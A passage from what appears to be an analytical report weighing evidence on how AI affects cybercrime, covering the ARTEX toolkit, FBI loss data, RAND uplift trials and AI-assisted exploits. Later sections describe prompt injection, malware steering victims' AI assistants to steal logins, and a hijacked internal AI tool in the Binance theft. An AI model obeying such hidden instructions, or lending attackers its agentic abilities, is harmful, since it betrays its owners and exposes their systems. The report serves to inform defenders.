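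If a person earning $20 an hour takes 15 minutes to research and write one message, each message costs $5, and at a click rate of 24.2% each click costs about $21. With AI, at three cents a message and a click rate of 10%, each click costs 30 cents. Writing to 7,700 people by hand would take one person almost a year of full-time work. AI could do it for about $231, which almost any criminal could afford, and would get roughly 770 clicks, fewer than half as many as the person would.

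This is the best evidence that AI makes part of an attack cheaper. It is also evidence that AI increases the scale of attacks, because a gang that could once tailor a message to a hundred people can now do it for thousands. It doesn't show that the whole attack becomes 70 times cheaper, because someone who clicks hasn't necessarily given away a password.

Phishing emails also matter less in large intrusions than they used to. In Kutscher's data, attackers got in through email phishing in 6% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, compared with 32% through software flaws and 11% through deceptive phone calls. Kutscher says email phishing declined because automated filters got better. If AI makes phone calls as cheap as it has made emails, the effect on companies could be considerably greater. Tools like the call centre Kaiser described suggest that criminals are trying to do this,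 but email click rates can't show whether it works.

### More attempts and more victims

Criminals made more attempts in 2025. CrowdStrike recorded 141% more spam email than in 2024, and ransomware gangs named a record number of victims on the websites where they publish stolen data.

Sending the same message to a million people cost almost nothing long before language models existed. AI reduces the work of making each message different, so a rise in tailored messages would be better evidence of its influence than a rise in total spam, which may consist largely of old templates.

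CrowdStrike's analysts thought rising cryptocurrency prices had also encouraged more crime by raising the potential payoff. Ransomware gangs usually collect payment in cryptocurrency, and over the same period the price of Bitcoin rose 55% and that of Monero, which is harder to trace, rose 89%. A gang that kept part of its takings in Bitcoin had a reason to expand in 2025 even if its costs hadn't changed.

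### The FBI's $893 million

If AI makes crime cheaper and easier to repeat, victims should eventually lose more money. The broadest US count comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from the public. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts losses at $20.877 billion for 2025, up 26% from $16.6 billion. It links $893 million of this, or 4.3%, to AI. AI-related complaints numbered 22,364, about 2.2% of all complaints.

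The FBI labels a report "AI related" if the information in it refers to artificial intelligence. The label doesn't mean that AI caused the loss or that an investigator confirmed its use. It may cover a victim who suspects a cloned voice, or someone who invested in a fake company that promised profits from AI, even if people wrote the whole sales pitch.

The proportion varies a lot between types of crime.

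| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
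| Ransomware | $32 million | $0 | 0% |

The ransomware row is the best sign that the count misses a lot of AI use. Only 16 of 3,611 ransomware complaints mention AI, and none of them includes a loss. Yet at least one group, Punk Spider, was using AI-written scripts that year. A company that finds its files locked can't know whether AI wrote the script unless an investigator recovers it and recognises the signs.

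Victims of fraud have the same difficulty. Someone who exchanged messages with a supposed investment adviser for three months can't tell whether a person or a language model wrote the replies, and the better the AI is, the less likely victims are to mention it. The FBI says criminals often use AI in investment scams to hold thousands of conversations at once, each worded differently. It compares the $632 million with total investment losses of more than $8 billion and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved.

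That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because the gap would look the same if most of the fraudsters hadn't used AI. Many of them have little need for it, since AI saves a gang less money on messages when it pays the people writing them little or nothing. Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, and the FBI says the gangs behind it, mostly in Southeast Asia, use victims of human trafficking as forced labour.

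Complaints that mention AI involve an average loss of about $40,000, compared with $20,700 for all complaints. Most of the difference comes from the type of crime. Investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI, makes up 71% of AI-related losses but only 41% of all losses. Investment complaints that mention AI average $145,000, compared with $118,500 for all investment complaints. Romance fraud complaints that mention AI average about $30,000, which is less than the overall romance fraud average of about $40,000.

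Many victims also never report a crime, as CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) pointed out. This makes the dollar amounts too low, but not necessarily AI's share, because victims of AI fraud may be as likely to report it as victims of other fraud.

### Whether AI explains the 26% rise

Losses rose by about $4.3 billion in 2025. Complainants connected $893 million in losses with AI. Even if none of those losses would have happened without AI, they would account for only about a fifth of the increase. To explain all of it, AI would have to have caused nearly five times as much loss as complainants reported. Undercounting on that scale is possible, given how little victims can see, but nothing in the FBI's data shows it.

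Reported losses grew fastest, in percentage terms, in the years when AI can have contributed least, which is another reason for doubt. They rose by about 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, before criminals had ChatGPT, compared with 21% in 2023, 33% in 2024 and 26% in 2025.

People over 60 reported $7.7 billion in losses in 2025, a 59% increase that accounts for roughly two-thirds of the rise in the national total. Only 1.6% of their complaints mention AI, slightly below the overall rate. The FBI attributes just over $5 million in losses, across victims of all ages, to "distress" calls in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble. Older people may be worse at recognising AI, or they may have more savings to steal.

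The FBI's total also includes little of the cost of the intrusions that CrowdStrike measures. Fraud accounts for about 85% of the reported losses. The ransomware figure of $32 million normally excludes lost business, staff time and repairs, and some companies report no amount. If faster breakouts are costing large companies more, the total will leave out most of the increase.

The FBI's tables for older victims mark the AI category as not captured in 2023 and 2024, so the $893 million can't be compared with an earlier figure. The report for 2026 should allow a first comparison, though the number could rise simply because more people have heard of AI fraud and mention it.

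## Whether AI gives unskilled criminals skills they lacked

Breakout times and reported losses don't identify the attackers, so they can't show whether AI has enabled attacks by people who couldn't have carried them out before. The most quoted evidence that it has is a November 2026 FBI alert about ARTEX, a toolkit that the bureau said people with very little training could use.

### What would count as uplift

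If an untrained member of the phishing gang uses an AI agent to get through a company's network, that counts as uplift only when he would have failed without the agent. He might have succeeded with a rented toolkit or help from someone on a criminal forum.

Researchers measure how much AI helps beginners with a randomised controlled trial. They recruit people of similar skill, choose half at random to use AI, and give everyone the same tasks. They compare two groups because someone who has already tried a task is no longer new to it, so the same person can't be tested fairly both with and without AI. If the trial is big enough, a large difference between the groups is probably due to the AI.

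A real break-in can also be evidence, but only if investigators learn something about the attacker, such as their work history or the questions they asked on forums. The victim's records are now less useful for judging the attacker's skill. When people typed their own commands, clumsy ones suggested a beginner, but a good AI agent issues competent commands whoever is using it, so a beginner's break-in may look like a professional's.

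### The FBI's alert on ARTEX

The FBI issued its alert on 13 November. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), on a local American news site, reproduces most of the text. A user of the ARTEX toolkit describes a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents turn it into commands and carry them out with little further help. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the user connects it to one, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or a Chinese model.

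According to the FBI, ARTEX enables "threat actors with minimal technical expertise" to run complex operations against several targets at once. Some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access (the kind an administrator has) in under three hours. That figure isn't comparable to CrowdStrike's 29-minute average breakout time, which is counted from when the intruder gets in.

The alert describes two campaigns. In one, attackers took personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In the other, they compromised a cloud backup service run by ConnectWise, which makes software for managing computers, and tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. The FBI didn't say how many of those attempts worked.

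The statement about expertise describes what the tool makes possible. The FBI repeated it in a list of risks under a heading that covers both observed capabilities and "potential uses". The alert cites sources for the three-hour figure and the South Korean thefts, but none for either sentence about expertise. It gives no example of a beginner who broke into anything, though the bureau may well know of cases it hasn't published.

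The three-hour figure doesn't show that AI gives unskilled criminals skills they lacked, because an expert using ARTEX could be that fast, and so could an expert without it if the network were badly defended. The best support in the alert is its statement that ARTEX is good at finding systems that get less attention from security teams, such as supplier portals and old services nobody has switched off. Searching for these mostly takes patience, and an agent can do it for a beginner. The agents' noisy activity may set off alarms, but they can finish before anyone responds, so a beginner who doesn't know how to stay hidden may still succeed.

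### Who has used it

Several of the known users are not beginners. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to hackers backed by the Chinese state, so one of the FBI's two main examples is probably the work of professionals.

The other case, the South Korean thefts, remains unsolved. The FBI called the thefts financially motivated, but in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), CrowdStrike could not identify the attacker. It could be an established gang or someone who had never stolen anything before.

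CrowdStrike also caught Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, using ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial language model to attack several high-value targets. The title of CrowdStrike's account, *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), suggests that the group wanted to expand its campaign. Professional spies need less help with basic skills, but they too can attack more organisations if AI agents do the repetitive work.

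Amazon found China-linked groups using ARTEX to steal login details for AI services. The groups then used the stolen accounts to run the AI that searched for more login details, so they didn't have to pay for it. Greig reported that Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, concluded that such toolkits let smaller groups run several campaigns at a scale they couldn't manage before. But small groups aren't necessarily unskilled, and AI mostly gives a team of two experts more time rather than skills they lacked.

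Beginners are at least likely to use the toolkit, given its availability. Its developer, whom The Wall Street Journal identified as the Chinese security engineer Li Puhua, said it was for authorised testing and took the code down on 8 October. By then other people had copied it, and a commercial version was on sale. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) counts 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the code came down.

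Some of those panels belong to researchers and professional testers. Carelessly leaving a control panel open to the whole internet is weak evidence of inexperience, because experienced people also leave default settings unchanged.

The FBI drew on an analysis of panels that attackers controlled, but its published finding was about which AI models the attackers used. Most of the models were Chinese, and DeepSeek's Flash models were the most popular because they were capable, fairly cheap and didn't visibly refuse requests presented as security testing. If the panels also kept the users' instructions, those would be much better evidence of skill. They could show whether a user just named a company and waited, which takes very little knowledge, or noticed that the agent had misread an error and corrected it, which clearly takes knowledge of the work.

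### What CISA and the FBI said in December

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated 30 November, names ARTEX and four similar toolkits. The agency had responded to "numerous incidents" involving these toolkits at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. Greig's *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies the attackers had hit.

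CISA said the toolkits do not change attackers' methods or the flaws they target. The toolkits add speed and scale, so attackers try more organisations and more ways into each one. This is close to Meyers's position, and it doesn't contradict the FBI's statement about minimal expertise, because beginners may not have been able to use those methods before. CISA made no claim about how skilled the attackers were.

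The FBI followed on 5 December with a public announcement, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which calls ARTEX one example of a wider shift towards largely automated attacks and says that campaigns since at least October had targeted governments and law enforcement. The title uses "super intelligence" because, as Skinner explained, an executive order from the Trump administration directs agencies to write that in place of "artificial intelligence". The term doesn't mean that the attackers had AI beyond human ability.

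The bureau advised organisations to let software cancel stolen logins and isolate affected machines, with people reviewing these actions afterwards. This advice is sensible against fast attacks whether the attackers are experts or beginners. The bureau announced no arrests and identified no groups, Skinner reported, so outsiders still could not examine the attackers' backgrounds. ThreatRoundup added that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

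Companies that help victims recover from cyberattacks told Reuters at the end of November that they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier, according to Greig. An influx of beginners could cause such a rise, but so could busier professionals. If 100 gangs each go from 10 breaches to 15, the total rises by 50%. It rises by the same amount if the gangs stay at 10 and 500 beginners manage one breach each. To tell which happened, we would need to know how many breaches investigators can trace to groups they already knew.

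### One attacker and three companies

CrowdStrike's account of three break-ins between 4 and 9 October shows in more detail how one person works with AI agents. CrowdStrike believes the same attacker was responsible for all three. The victims all used Apereo CAS, open-source software that lets employees reach many applications with a single login. *CrowdStrike warns of AI-assisted attacks on Apereo CAS* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes what happened at each company.

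| Victim | What the attacker obtained | How the attack went |
|---|---|---|
| American logistics company | A directory of user accounts, and login passes for six applications | Tried to break out of a closed-off part of the system, apparently without success |
| Multinational insurance company | About 9,000 secrets used to generate one-time login codes, and other keys | Removed tools and traces before leaving |
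| American insurance company | Passwords and a key that proves a website's identity | Used only software already on the servers |

The theft of the 9,000 secrets shows a limit of the second login check that Augenbaum recommends. Anyone who has an employee's secret can generate the same codes as the employee's phone. Until the company replaces the secrets, the codes don't protect an account whose password the attacker also has.

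The attacks became faster and more complex from the first company to the third. At the third, the attacker took about six minutes to figure out how the insurer's own encryption worked, then unlocked stored passwords. The session lasted 74 minutes, according to CyberScoop.

Commands arrived in bursts, seconds apart, followed by pauses of several minutes, and then the attack changed objective. CrowdStrike's analysts took this as a sign that a person was stepping in at important points, while the AI wrote commands, worked out why some had failed and adjusted. The operator also used stolen data to plan later attacks. Meyers told CyberScoop that this went beyond "point at the target and hit go" and reflected "a more savvy user".

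CrowdStrike, however, wrote in its own report that "the skill barrier for this class of attack has effectively collapsed". An attack by a savvy user doesn't seem to be evidence of that.

Both statements could be true if they apply to different skills. Taking apart an unfamiliar company's encryption normally requires a specialist, and the AI seems to have done much of that work in six minutes. Somebody still had to recognise which stolen material was valuable and decide where to go next. The barrier may have collapsed for the specialist work while judgement remained scarce. On that reading, AI let an already competent person do more, which is uplift, but not for a beginner.

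The evidence that the operator was skilled is indirect too. A beginner might also pause for five minutes, read a summary the agent had written and accept its suggestion for the next step. To tell a skilled operator from someone just following the agent's suggestions, CrowdStrike would need to see what the person typed. It hasn't named the attacker. A few traces of language suggest a Turkish speaker, and the motive could be money or espionage.

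CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker used a customised version of GLM, an open Chinese model, so the attacker probably didn't use one of the leading American models. If the attacker customised it, that is another sign of ability, but anyone can download models that others have modified.

A CrowdStrike report from 21 October, which Geller covered, had stronger evidence that the barrier was low. It compared four attackers by their "harness", the software that connects a language model to tools and so makes it an agent. Two of the harnesses were sophisticated and two were simple, but the attackers with simple ones still broke into "numerous organizations". CrowdStrike pointed to how much AI use attackers could afford, rather than engineering complexity, as the main obstacle to running such attacks on a larger scale.

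This suggests that building the system takes less expertise than one might think. The builders may still have had expertise, since an expert who saw no need for a better harness might also build a simple one.

A case from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has the same weakness. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, a warning from a University of Texas security centre, describes a man in the Chinese city of Zhuhai who built an automated attack system from an open-source framework and a model with few restrictions. The system did "hundreds of hours" of target selection in minutes. Unit 42 called the technical barrier low and falling. The man had no state backing, but someone who can build such a system is hardly a beginner. A real test of Unit 42's claim would look at people who download a finished version.

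### Trials with and without AI

RAND, an American research organisation, ran a controlled trial for the UK government's AI Security Institute, mainly to learn what AI does for lower-skilled attackers. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes the design. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, half of them with AI tools, attempted challenges that involved working through networks, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. RAND grouped the participants by skill to compare beginners with people who knew more.

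The AI made little measurable difference, according to the follow-up by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. Participants generally struggled even with the AI, and the gap between the groups was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could explain it. People with AI almost never solved the harder challenges.

A statistically insignificant result doesn't prove that AI had no effect. If 30% of people would solve a particular challenge without AI, the trial, with about 78 people in each group, could reliably detect an improvement only if AI raised that share to a little over 50%. A rise from 30% to 40% would matter a great deal to potential victims, but a trial this size would usually miss it. Comparing only beginners would make the groups even smaller.

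The failures on the harder challenges are more convincing, because if AI had let most people solve them, even a fairly small trial would have shown it. So in late 2025, giving someone AI did not turn them into an expert attacker. Real criminals have some advantages over volunteers. They can spend weeks on an attack and have thousands of possible targets, so they can abandon whatever proves difficult. But they also face defenders who may be watching, and one mistake can end the attack.

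RAND's view changed within months. In the follow-up, published on 25 June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues compared AI agents with humans on offensive tasks. They concluded that AI as of April 2026 made attacking skills much more widely available, "even without special expertise", than 2025's language models had.

The reasoning is that if an agent can complete a task by itself, its user doesn't need to know how. This is a good argument for tasks the agent finishes alone, but a weaker one for the many attacks in which it gets stuck, because the user then has to understand the problem well enough to help. An agent's score is therefore only indirect evidence of what a beginner could do with it, and repeating the first trial with newer agents would be a better test.

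*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a much smaller study, came closer to showing how a beginner uses an agent. An undergraduate who had never hacked anything used an agent framework on capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The student aimed to approach the results from a national competition. With the agent's help, the student explored many strategies and spent little time on each. But the study had one participant and no comparison group, so it can't show how the student would have done without AI. The paper focuses mainly on education and warns that students could become dependent on the tool.

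None of these studies tested beginners with ARTEX, which appeared only in July 2026. The FBI's statement about minimal expertise is consistent with RAND's later view but not with RAND's earlier trial, most likely because the tools improved a lot in between. It is therefore plausible that AI makes beginners more capable as of late 2026, but the evidence is mainly about what agents can do, with little direct evidence about the people using them.

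### How soon criminals get new abilities

If uplift depends on how good the AI is, it also depends on how long criminals wait for the best models. Those who want to avoid the controls on closed models have to wait until an open one catches up. If that takes six months, a hacking skill that first appears in a closed model in January would be available in an open one by July.

AI's ability to do security tasks can change a lot in six months. The AI Security Institute measures progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete on its own, based on how long they would take a human expert. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of tasks AI completes 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, and newer models have since beaten the projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is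 speeding past earlier projections*.

With a doubling every 4.7 months, a six-month lag would be about 1.3 doublings. If the best closed model could complete tasks that take an expert ten hours, the best open model could complete tasks that take an expert about four. If progress speeds up, the same six-month lag leaves a larger gap in ability.

That gap protects victims only if breaking their defences requires the better model. Both models can already break into a company through an old supplier portal that an expert could breach in an hour. For harder targets, a lag of that length would give defenders who have the closed models half a year to find and fix their weaknesses first.

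A six-month lag would fit the events of 2026 fairly well. If RAND's conclusion about April 2026 was based on closed models, open models of similar ability would have been expected around October. CrowdStrike and the FBI described attacks with Chinese models in October and November. But criminals had been using ARTEX since August, so the wait for better models can't be the whole explanation. A good harness can also let the same model do more.

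Some criminals may be further behind because they don't use the best open models. Many ARTEX users chose DeepSeek's Flash models partly for their low price, and cheap models are often weaker. Others may not have to wait, because ARTEX also works with Claude and GPT, and a stolen login gives access to the newest version until the company notices or the model refuses.

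## Whether AI has produced new kinds of attack

AI could also make experts more capable by letting them do something no attacker had done before. The best-known possible example from 2025 is LameHug, a spying program used by the Russian group Fancy Bear, which queried a language model while running. CrowdStrike had never seen the group's malware do that before.

### LameHug's new design and familiar results

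LameHug, a spying program, got its commands from an AI model, whereas most such programs carry theirs inside them. It contained two written requests, one for commands to collect details about the computer and its network and one for commands to copy the user's documents. It sent these over the internet to Qwen2.5-Coder, a Chinese model available through Hugging Face. LameHug then ran whatever commands the model returned and sent the attackers what it had gathered.

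CrowdStrike's analysts had good reason to be unimpressed. LameHug could have stolen the same documents if a programmer had written the same commands in advance. Fancy Bear had set the model to answer as predictably as possible, so LameHug made little use of the model's ability to adapt. Relying on a model also added a way to fail, because LameHug would have had no commands to run if the victim's network had blocked Hugging Face.

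Some antivirus software checks a file for known malicious commands before the file runs. LameHug's file didn't contain the commands it would use, and CrowdStrike's analysts thought Fancy Bear might have designed it that way to get past such checks. But the file did contain the two requests, so defenders who had caught one copy could search for those.

Google considered such programs more significant. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described malware that changes its behaviour while running as "a new operational phase of AI abuse". The two companies disagree less than their wording suggests, because Google's point was that attackers had begun using such programs in real operations, while CrowdStrike's was that Fancy Bear had gained little from using them.

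PromptSpy, a later program that takes over Android phones, made better use of a model. It sends Google's Gemini a description of the buttons and text on the screen, and Gemini replies with where to tap or swipe. A fixed list of commands does this badly because every app looks different. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) called PromptSpy a notable advance on Android spying programs that rely heavily on a person to steer them. But PromptSpy mostly saves the operator time, since a person with remote control of the phone could tap the same buttons. Google disabled the attacker's accounts and other resources, and found no apps containing PromptSpy in its app store.

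Attackers have also used AI to disguise malware. LongStream, a program that Google linked to attacks on Ukrainian organisations, checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times only to look like a harmless administrative tool. Malware authors were padding their programs with useless code long before AI could write it.

### The zero-day that Google traced to AI

There is better evidence that AI has extended what skilled criminals can do. On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. Several well-known criminal groups had been planning to use it against many victims at once.

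The flaw was in a popular open-source program for managing computers through a web browser. Google did not name the program. The flaw let an intruder skip the second login check, but the intruder still needed a valid username and password. So one of Augenbaum's two main precautions, the second check, would have failed, but the other, a strong password used nowhere else, could still have kept the criminals out.

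Google inferred the use of AI from the exploit, a short Python program. It contained far more teaching notes than a criminal would normally write, and its tidy layout resembled a textbook example. It also gave the flaw a made-up severity score. Language models often invent such plausible details, while a person would have had little reason to make up a score for a secret flaw. Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped find the flaw and turn it into a working attack, but did not believe the model was Gemini.

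These clues are much stronger evidence about who wrote the program than about who found the flaw. A skilled person could have found the flaw by hand and then asked a model to write the code, and the program would have had the same notes and invented score.

Google thinks AI helped with the discovery partly because of the kind of mistake involved. The software's developer had added an exception that trusted some logins when it shouldn't have. Automated testing tools mostly look for crashes and mishandled input, so they were unlikely to catch an exception that worked as the developer intended. A language model can read the program, work out what the login check is for and notice that the exception defeats it. Human reviewers can do that too, so Google's conclusion about the discovery is plausible but less certain than its conclusion about the code.

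Google reported no victims. It told the software's maker about the flaw and thought it might have stopped the criminals before they could use the exploit. Mistakes in the criminals' implementation probably also hindered its use, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), and the maker has since released a fix. So this case shows that criminals could get a new exploit with AI's help, but not that they could profit from it.

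### A new flaw or a new type of attack

A flaw can be unknown to the software's maker and still lead to a familiar type of attack. Developers have long left exceptions in login checks, and the fix is still to remove the exception and have customers install the update.

A new type of attack is much rarer. One example is Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018. To save time, processors predict which instructions they will need next and start running them early. The researchers found that wrong predictions leave traces from which an attacker can work out passwords and other secrets. Reviewing a program for the usual mistakes would not have revealed the problem, because a program with no mistakes could still be vulnerable. Makers of processors, operating systems and browsers had to change their products.

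Defenders know how to respond to a faulty login check, like the one in the exploit Google found, as soon as they learn about it. Attackers can do severe harm before then, but the defenders' general methods still work. If AI produced something like Spectre for a criminal gang, defenders would have no experience to guide their response.

Attackers have also trained AI in ways that favour finding known types of flaw. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw some of them experimenting with an add-on for Claude that contained lessons from more than 85,000 real vulnerabilities, collected by the Chinese platform WooYun between 2010 and 2016. The add-on should make the model better at spotting mistakes like those people had already found. The model might still combine them in new ways, but the add-on wasn't designed for that.

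APT45, a North Korean group, sent an AI model thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and test published demonstrations of how to exploit them. Google judged that this gave the group a larger stock of working exploits than it could practically have managed without AI. This increase in scale starts to look like an increase in capability, because a group with hundreds of exploits, even for known flaws, can attack companies that would have been safe from a group with ten.

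### From laboratory tests to a university server

By October, researchers had shown that AI could do some of the hardest work in this field. Modern browsers isolate web pages from the rest of the computer, so an attacker usually has to exploit several flaws in sequence to take control through a web page. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) reports that the security company XBOW used a publicly available OpenAI model to build such a sequence for Chrome, from three flaws, in six days. The article's headline values the result at $250,000. An unreleased Anthropic model built five working sequences against major browsers and operating systems, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026).

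Software makers have fixed the flaws in both cases. Specialists at companies that work on AI ran both tests, and one of the models wasn't available to criminals. The tests show what a skilled attacker with a similar model could do. XBOW's result is more worrying because its model was public.

Google's next findings about real attacks, in November, were mostly about speed. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) described an attackers' AI framework that identified the flaws fixed by security updates, then produced exploits for them. The framework also launched attacks without human input, according to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026). Attackers have compared old and new versions of software for decades, because an update shows where the mistake was. Automating the whole process gives companies less time to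 install the update, but a company that has already installed it is safe from that exploit. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) also described attackers using teams of AI agents to speed up multi-stage intrusions.

An attack on a university the same month is harder to explain by speed alone. Suspected China-linked hackers used Cairn, an open-source framework for security testing, to direct AI agents at one of its servers. Zorz (2026) reports in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* that the agents failed to break in for a day. They then exploited a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, an AI program for labelling medical images, and gained full control of the server. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) credited the agents with finding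 the flaw and noted that no fixed version had been released. CISA added the flaw to its list of those attackers are already using, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026).

This goes further than the exploit in Google's May report, because the attackers used the flaw successfully against a real victim. It also suggests that attackers may not need to have a zero-day ready if agents can find one after everything else has failed. Attackers have usually found or bought zero-days beforehand and saved them for valuable targets, since each use risks exposing the flaw.

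The number of programs on a server then matters a great deal. Suppose a server runs 40 programs and an agent has a 2% chance of finding a usable unknown flaw in each. If those chances are independent, the agent has about a 55% chance of finding at least one. The real odds are unknown and would vary widely, but removing unneeded programs would reduce the risk regardless.

Other claims about AI and new attacks rest on weaker evidence. In April, thieves widely believed to be linked to North Korea stole almost $600 million in two cryptocurrency thefts a little over two weeks apart. Nick Carlsen, an investigator at the blockchain forensics company TRM Labs, told the Miami Herald that the leap in sophistication made it highly likely that AI had helped. He knows these groups well, but they could also have improved through practice or by recruiting better programmers. Very large thefts were also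 not new for North Korean hackers, who had stolen far more in a single theft in 2025.

### When the victim's AI becomes a way in

Companies that adopt AI give attackers something new to attack. In August 2025 an unidentified attacker put tampered versions of Nx, a tool for building software, on a public site where programmers download code. When developers installed them, hidden code instructed AI assistants already on their computers, such as Claude and Gemini, to produce commands for stealing logins and cryptocurrency. In February 2026 CrowdStrike reported that the code had run on the systems of more than 90 of its customers, but it did not say how many of them lost anything. The figure is often taken as a sign that adopting AI exposes companies to new attacks, though it covers only this campaign.

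Tampering with software that other people download is an old method, and the attacker could have written the commands in advance, as Fancy Bear could have for LameHug. Using the victims' own assistants had some practical advantages, since they were already installed, their owners trusted them with files, and the attacker didn't have to pay for a model.

Some attacks on AI systems target the software around the AI model rather than trick the model itself. Since April 2025, attackers have exploited an ordinary software flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI agents, and one ransomware gang used the flaw to leave hundreds of ransom notes. Other attackers published a fake version of a connector that lets AI agents send email, and it forwarded users' messages to them. In March 2026, a criminal group tampered with LiteLLM, which connects programs to AI models, and used it to collect passwords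 for cloud services. Google Threat Intelligence Group described such attacks as traditional methods, and said that early in 2026 attackers had made no breakthrough against the core security of the leading models.

Prompt injection is more plausibly a new type of attack. Attackers hide instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the system follows their instructions instead of its owner's. This works because a language model receives instructions and the material it processes as the same kind of text and can confuse the two. In one case in CrowdStrike's February report, attackers hid text in a phishing email to confuse an AI system that was sorting the mail. The analysts noted that such tricks hadn't yet worked consistently at scale.

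Prompt injection became possible only when organisations started using language models for real work. The attack is new because its victims use AI, but an attacker can write the hidden text without AI. It is therefore weak evidence that AI has made attackers smarter.

### The Binance theft

The most expensive example of a victim's AI helping an attacker is the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. In Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, the company suspected an engineer's compromised laptop. Its fuller report on 3 November described five months of preparation, which Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, set out:

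- **June:** An engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool that he had found through a search engine. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his logins, but the attackers had already learned about his colleagues.
- **September:** Another engineer, who was looking for a new job, heard from a supposed project director at a company that didn't exist. After several interviews, including a video call with its "chief executive", he downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
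- **20 October:** The attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two wallet developers.
- **29 October:** Using stolen logins, they ran a malicious script against the service that approves withdrawals. Within four minutes they had emptied five wallets of more than 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, and they then moved on to bitcoin and others.

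The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, though North Korea denied it. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen money.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the new thing was that the victim had AI, "not that the attacker had AI". He said every other step was classic and "none of it required a model". He also called the Binance hack the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. The Nx campaign had raised that question more than a year earlier, although its known losses were far smaller.

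Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, put more weight on the attackers' AI. "AI is just making hacking so much easier now," he said in an interview quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). Constantin's *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (2026) reported that security experts also believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. That could well be true here, since AI could have helped to invent the fake company or prepare the interviews even if the attack didn't require it. But the only AI Constantin mentioned in describing Binance's own investigation was Binance's.

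The hijacked AI tool made the attackers somewhat more capable if it worked out a route to the two developers that they couldn't have found themselves. It was only a new weakness if they could have reached the same developers through an ordinary remote-management program with the same access to Binance's developers' systems. A record of what they asked the tool to do would settle this. For now, the simpler explanation is that the tool was only a weakness, because the attackers were already skilled enough to compromise two engineers without it.

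CrowdStrike's analysts warned in February that attackers could turn a trusted AI agent into a kind of malicious insider. Companies have long dealt with human insiders by limiting what each person can access and requiring a second person to approve large payments. They can apply both measures to AI tools too.

Segal's advice is even less technical. He recommends running unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer the user can delete afterwards. He also wants companies to promise in advance not to punish employees who report a suspicious job interview, since someone secretly looking for work has a reason to keep quiet.

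### How long "not smarter" held

Augenbaum's "not smarter" describes skilled attackers in 2025 well. CrowdStrike found that AI mainly improved known methods "rather than creating novel attack vectors". Google, which has its own investigators, gave no example from that year of AI enabling an attack that defenders didn't know how to handle.

"Not smarter" fits 2026 less well, and for finding new ways into software it was out of date by November at the latest. In May, criminals had an exploit for an unknown flaw that AI had probably helped them find, although it has no known victims. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July also used unknown flaws, though no criminal was directing them. By November, AI agents had found another unknown flaw during an attack and used it to take over a server.

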